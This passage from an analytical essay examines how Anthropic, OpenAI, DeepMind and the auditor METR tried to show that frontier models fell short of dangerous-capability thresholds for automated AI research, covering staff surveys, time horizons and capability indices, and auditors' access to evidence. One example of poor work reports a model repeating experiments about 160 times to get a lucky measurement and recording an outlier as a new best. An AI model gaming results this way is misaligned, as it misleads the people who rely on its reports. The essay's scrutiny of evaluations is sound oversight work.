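Some conclusions were better supported. DeepMind's scores on cyberattacks were low enough to suggest that Gemini lacked the ability, although the company didn't publish its pass marks. OpenAI, by contrast, said its models couldn't do well enough on professional-level hacking puzzles, but its Deep Research system solved 70% of them without using the internet. OpenAI didn't say what score would have been enough.

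The critic also doubted the scores themselves. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, but METR had got 0.51 from the older model. The difference between the two testers' scores for the older model was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic said that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but didn't explain why. When Google DeepMind rescored its only test of AI research to allow several attempts, the result rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

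One reader of the critique defended the companies' conclusions despite the high scores. The reader argued that tests leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as keeping track of a long project and learning from experience, so a model can beat experts on a test and still be of little use. This may well be true, and it would supply the missing step between the scores and the conclusions. But the conclusions would then depend on a claim about memory and learning that the companies hadn't stated, and the test scores would provide almost no support for them.

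### The Opus 4.6 survey

By February 2026, Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had saturated most of the tests that could show it was too weak to automate AI research. To judge whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic wrote in its Risk Report that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

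METR published a review of this argument on 8 May 2026. It came in two versions because Anthropic was expected to correct its report after reading the first. The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026), goes through the survey in detail.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five of the 16 participants first chose something higher. Anthropic messaged those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four ended up at the lowest answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, although Anthropic told METR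 that this person had clearly been answering a different one. METR objected that "none of the participants" was inaccurate, because 15 people had put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one hadn't said.

Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to suspect strong pressure, but thought people might find it harder to stand by an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. And if some of the other eleven had misread the question and underrated the model, the follow-ups would not have caught the mistake.

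The wording may also have biased answers in the same direction. Staff read in the survey's title and first line that it would help rule a safety level in or out, and the key question appeared under a label about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered these issues minor, along with the small sample.

METR rated the coarse answer options as a significant issue, and they weaken the argument the most. If all 16 people privately thought there was a 30% chance that the model was about to cross the threshold, they would all tick the lowest box, and Anthropic could still truthfully report that everyone agreed. Asking 160 people to choose from the same boxes wouldn't help. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write down any percentage.

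Even a better form would record only what staff believed. METR had learned from its own randomized trials that people are bad at judging how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical that people could judge the most anyone could achieve with a model they themselves had hardly used, which is the judgement an upper bound requires.

METR also marked itself "uncertain" on whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low. Even if the staff were right, AI might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people only chose the direction of research. That isn't full automation, but it could speed up progress enormously. Anthropic had also assumed, without arguing for it, that automation of AI research would give early warning of automation in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably correct.

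### The evidence METR used instead

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. Anthropic had also shown it private material, including examples of the model's mistakes and results from an index of overall capability, which METR found helpful but still not enough.

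The deciding evidence came mostly from outside the company. METR had its own test results, and it noted that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model substantially automating a risky field of science.

Public use is in some ways a better search for hidden ability than any test team could carry out. Many people tried setups that nobody at Anthropic would have thought of, and a company that automated its research with Opus 4.6 would have had good commercial reasons to say so, though a weapons programme would not. But this evidence exists only because Anthropic had already released the model, so it can support a verdict in May but couldn't have supported the release in February.

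METR's best-known measurement gave weaker support for inability conclusions than it appears to. METR put the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval reached 60 hours. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which it crosses 50%. Failures on long tasks limit the upper end of the interval. Opus 4.6 succeeded on more than 80% of the tasks, and the leading models could by then reliably do all but a dozen or so, which left few failures to constrain the curve. If a handful of those remaining tasks were unusually hard for some accidental reason, the true time horizon could be much longer.

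Three months earlier, METR had argued that a model with a 20-hour horizon would still be too weak for the two dangers it was considering at OpenAI. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is below 20 hours, but the interval extends to three times that. The result was still useful as a lower bound.

METR could add longer tasks, but they are expensive. To calibrate 50 new 32-hour tasks, with two people attempting each one, it would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars. Models would also keep improving while testers built the tasks. A METR researcher who made this calculation in early 2026, speaking personally, forecast that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models.

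This forecast is about tests, so it could come true even if the models were still harmless. So far it seems to be coming true. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were already unusable in June, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Mythos Preview and the capability trend

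In April, Anthropic ran several of the old research tests on Mythos Preview, but only to compare it with earlier models. It said the tests no longer gave evidence that a model fell short.

Anthropic also repeated the survey, with 18 people. One thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as they had with Opus 4.6, but this time it didn't hold those discussions. That makes the second survey more trustworthy than the first, but its answers mattered less because the threshold had changed. Under version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the threshold is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example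 by doubling its pace.

For the second condition, Anthropic introduced a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses the results of about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. Anthropic fits one line to the scores of its earlier leading models and another to those of its recent ones, then divides the second slope by the first. A ratio of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast as before.

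Anthropic explained that this works as a rule-out measure. If progress as a whole isn't speeding up, AI can't be speeding it up. But on its first outing the measure found a speed-up. The ratio came out between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the earlier period ended, so it couldn't rule out the threshold. Anthropic then had to argue that AI wasn't the cause, and gave four reasons:

- The staff involved said that the gains came from human research advances, made without significant help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details are secret.
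- The slope reflects the models that helped to build Mythos Preview. What Mythos Preview itself would contribute to its successors hadn't happened yet.
- Staff estimated that the model multiplied their productivity by about four, but research also needs computing power. Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of progress this way would take roughly ten times as much uplift.
- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution shrank when somebody looked into them.

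The second reason is correct, but it doesn't help Anthropic much. If the measure can't implicate the new model, it can't clear it either.

The third involves a large discount. If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' productivity, and a 40-fold gain would only double it, then a fourfold gain speeds it up by about 30%:

$$4^{\alpha} \approx 1.3, \qquad\text{where}\qquad 40^{\alpha} = 2.$$

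How close Mythos Preview was to the threshold thus depends on $\alpha$, which nobody has measured well. The productivity figure is also disputed. METR later suspected that the staff's fourfold estimate was too high. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead used Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024 to conclude that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree, and the conclusion assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

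In the end Anthropic relied most on its own daily use of the model, where the model didn't seem close to replacing its researchers. In one of the examples of poor work it published, the model had finished an optimization task and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating the same code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best. Such an example shows that the model sometimes lacks judgement, but not that better prompting couldn't fix the problem. Anthropic's stronger evidence on that point is that several full-time employees had worked on such faults for months without getting rid of them.

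Outside testers gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers severely limited its time, so the results were only a lower bound on its ability. Anthropic concluded, with "less confidence than for any prior model", that the model was below the threshold.

### The August Risk Report and a disputed threshold

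Mythos 5 followed in June. Anthropic described the model's research abilities as on the expected trend, but called its judgement that the model fell short of the higher biology threshold "much less clear" than for earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July and included a revised threshold for automated research. It rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before because Anthropic's most concrete tests had saturated and the company saw early signs of possible acceleration.

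The public and private versions of that report gave different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

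When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it dropped all the old research tests and added a new one, CoBench. The model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages from a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

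CoBench is a proper rule-out test because it uses a necessary proxy, and Anthropic states the mark and the reason for it, which is more than readers got for o3. Its weak point is elicitation. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic noticed that Mythos 5.1 tended to stop investigating sooner, but doubted that this affected the score much. CoBench also addresses only the first half of the threshold, since AI could double the pace of research without replacing everybody.

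For the second half, Anthropic used its index again, and Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98. Most of its interval, 158.20 to 169.00, overlaps with the intervals for Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump and that progress had since continued at the old rate.

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and came to a different view in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Lorica, in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes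 other companies' models. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

A one-time jump and a faster rate are hard to tell apart over a single year. If an index normally rises by 10 points a year, a one-time jump of 9 points makes that year look 1.9 times as fast, even if the underlying rate hasn't changed. A few more model releases should show which one happened.

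In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Cotra reads the policy as requiring progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

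Part of the dispute is about what has to double. If it is the overall pace, the interval around METR's estimate of 1.9 easily includes 2. If AI's contribution alone has to double the pace, attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI lowers the estimate to about 1.7. Anthropic used the stricter wording in the September card, where it looked for a sustained, "AI-attributable" doubling.

Four days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced its newest models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It again decided that the threshold for automated research didn't apply. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz accepted the company's decisions on biology and misalignment but objected strongly to this one, citing METR's estimate.

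METR's interval for Mythos 5.2 runs from well below the threshold to well above it. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, that result would have counted as a failure to rule the threshold out. Anthropic may be right that the model falls short, but the public evidence better supports the conclusion that we can't tell.

### Whether the replacements can set an upper bound

As tests saturate, developers have turned to trials with people, expert judgement and outside auditors. These don't all do the same job.

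An uplift trial compares people who have the model with similar people who don't. It comes closest to replacing a rule-out test, because it measures help to real users and gives a confidence interval. The upper end of that interval limits how large the average benefit could plausibly be, but only for people with training and time similar to the participants'. In a small trial, this limit is loose. If none of 20 novices with the model succeeds, their true success rate could still be nearly 14%, as in a test with 20 failed runs. Trials are also slow, as Anthropic found with its laboratory study.

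Developers sometimes run quicker exercises without a comparison group. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had five teams spend 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team had the model and an expert in using it. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had only general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

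This result is awkward for Anthropic, whose higher biology threshold is about replacing scarce expertise. Anthropic still ruled out that the model had reached it, because the model rarely had new ideas, gave over-optimistic plans, and made mistakes that usually only experts caught. These are real reasons, and they came from people who had worked with the model at length. But the exercise can't set a limit on how much the model adds, because no team worked without it.

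Experts can judge things that no test measures, but only from what they managed to get out of the model. Three chemistry experts tried Mythos 5.1. Two rated it as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0 out of 4. A developer that wants an upper bound should use the highest rating, since an attacker may be as good at using the model as the most successful expert. Anthropic could say that no expert had yet given the top score of 4, which means help at the level of a world-leading specialist, but this is useful evidence only about the experts it asked.

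Experts also need a standard to judge results against. Graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that this fell short of the threshold but asked what number would have crossed it. The critic had asked a similar question about o3 the year before.

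Outside auditors don't measure the model's limits just by being independent. They can check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion, and METR has shown that this is worth doing. It found the respondent whom Anthropic had miscounted, and it published its disagreement about the July models. Yet an auditor's upper bound can be only as good as the data behind it, and outsiders may not get to see those data. Three of METR's reviews of Anthropic's work in 2026 show how the terms varied:

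| Subject of the review | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over publication | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | The report and private supporting material | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Pace of AI research, October | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

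The second was a light review, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they expected different terms in future. For the third, Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers. METR listed what it could and couldn't discuss and added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

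Readers have therefore had to take more on trust when auditors had better access. After testing Mythos 5.1, METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In a footnote, METR said that another source, which it couldn't disclose, had made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities.
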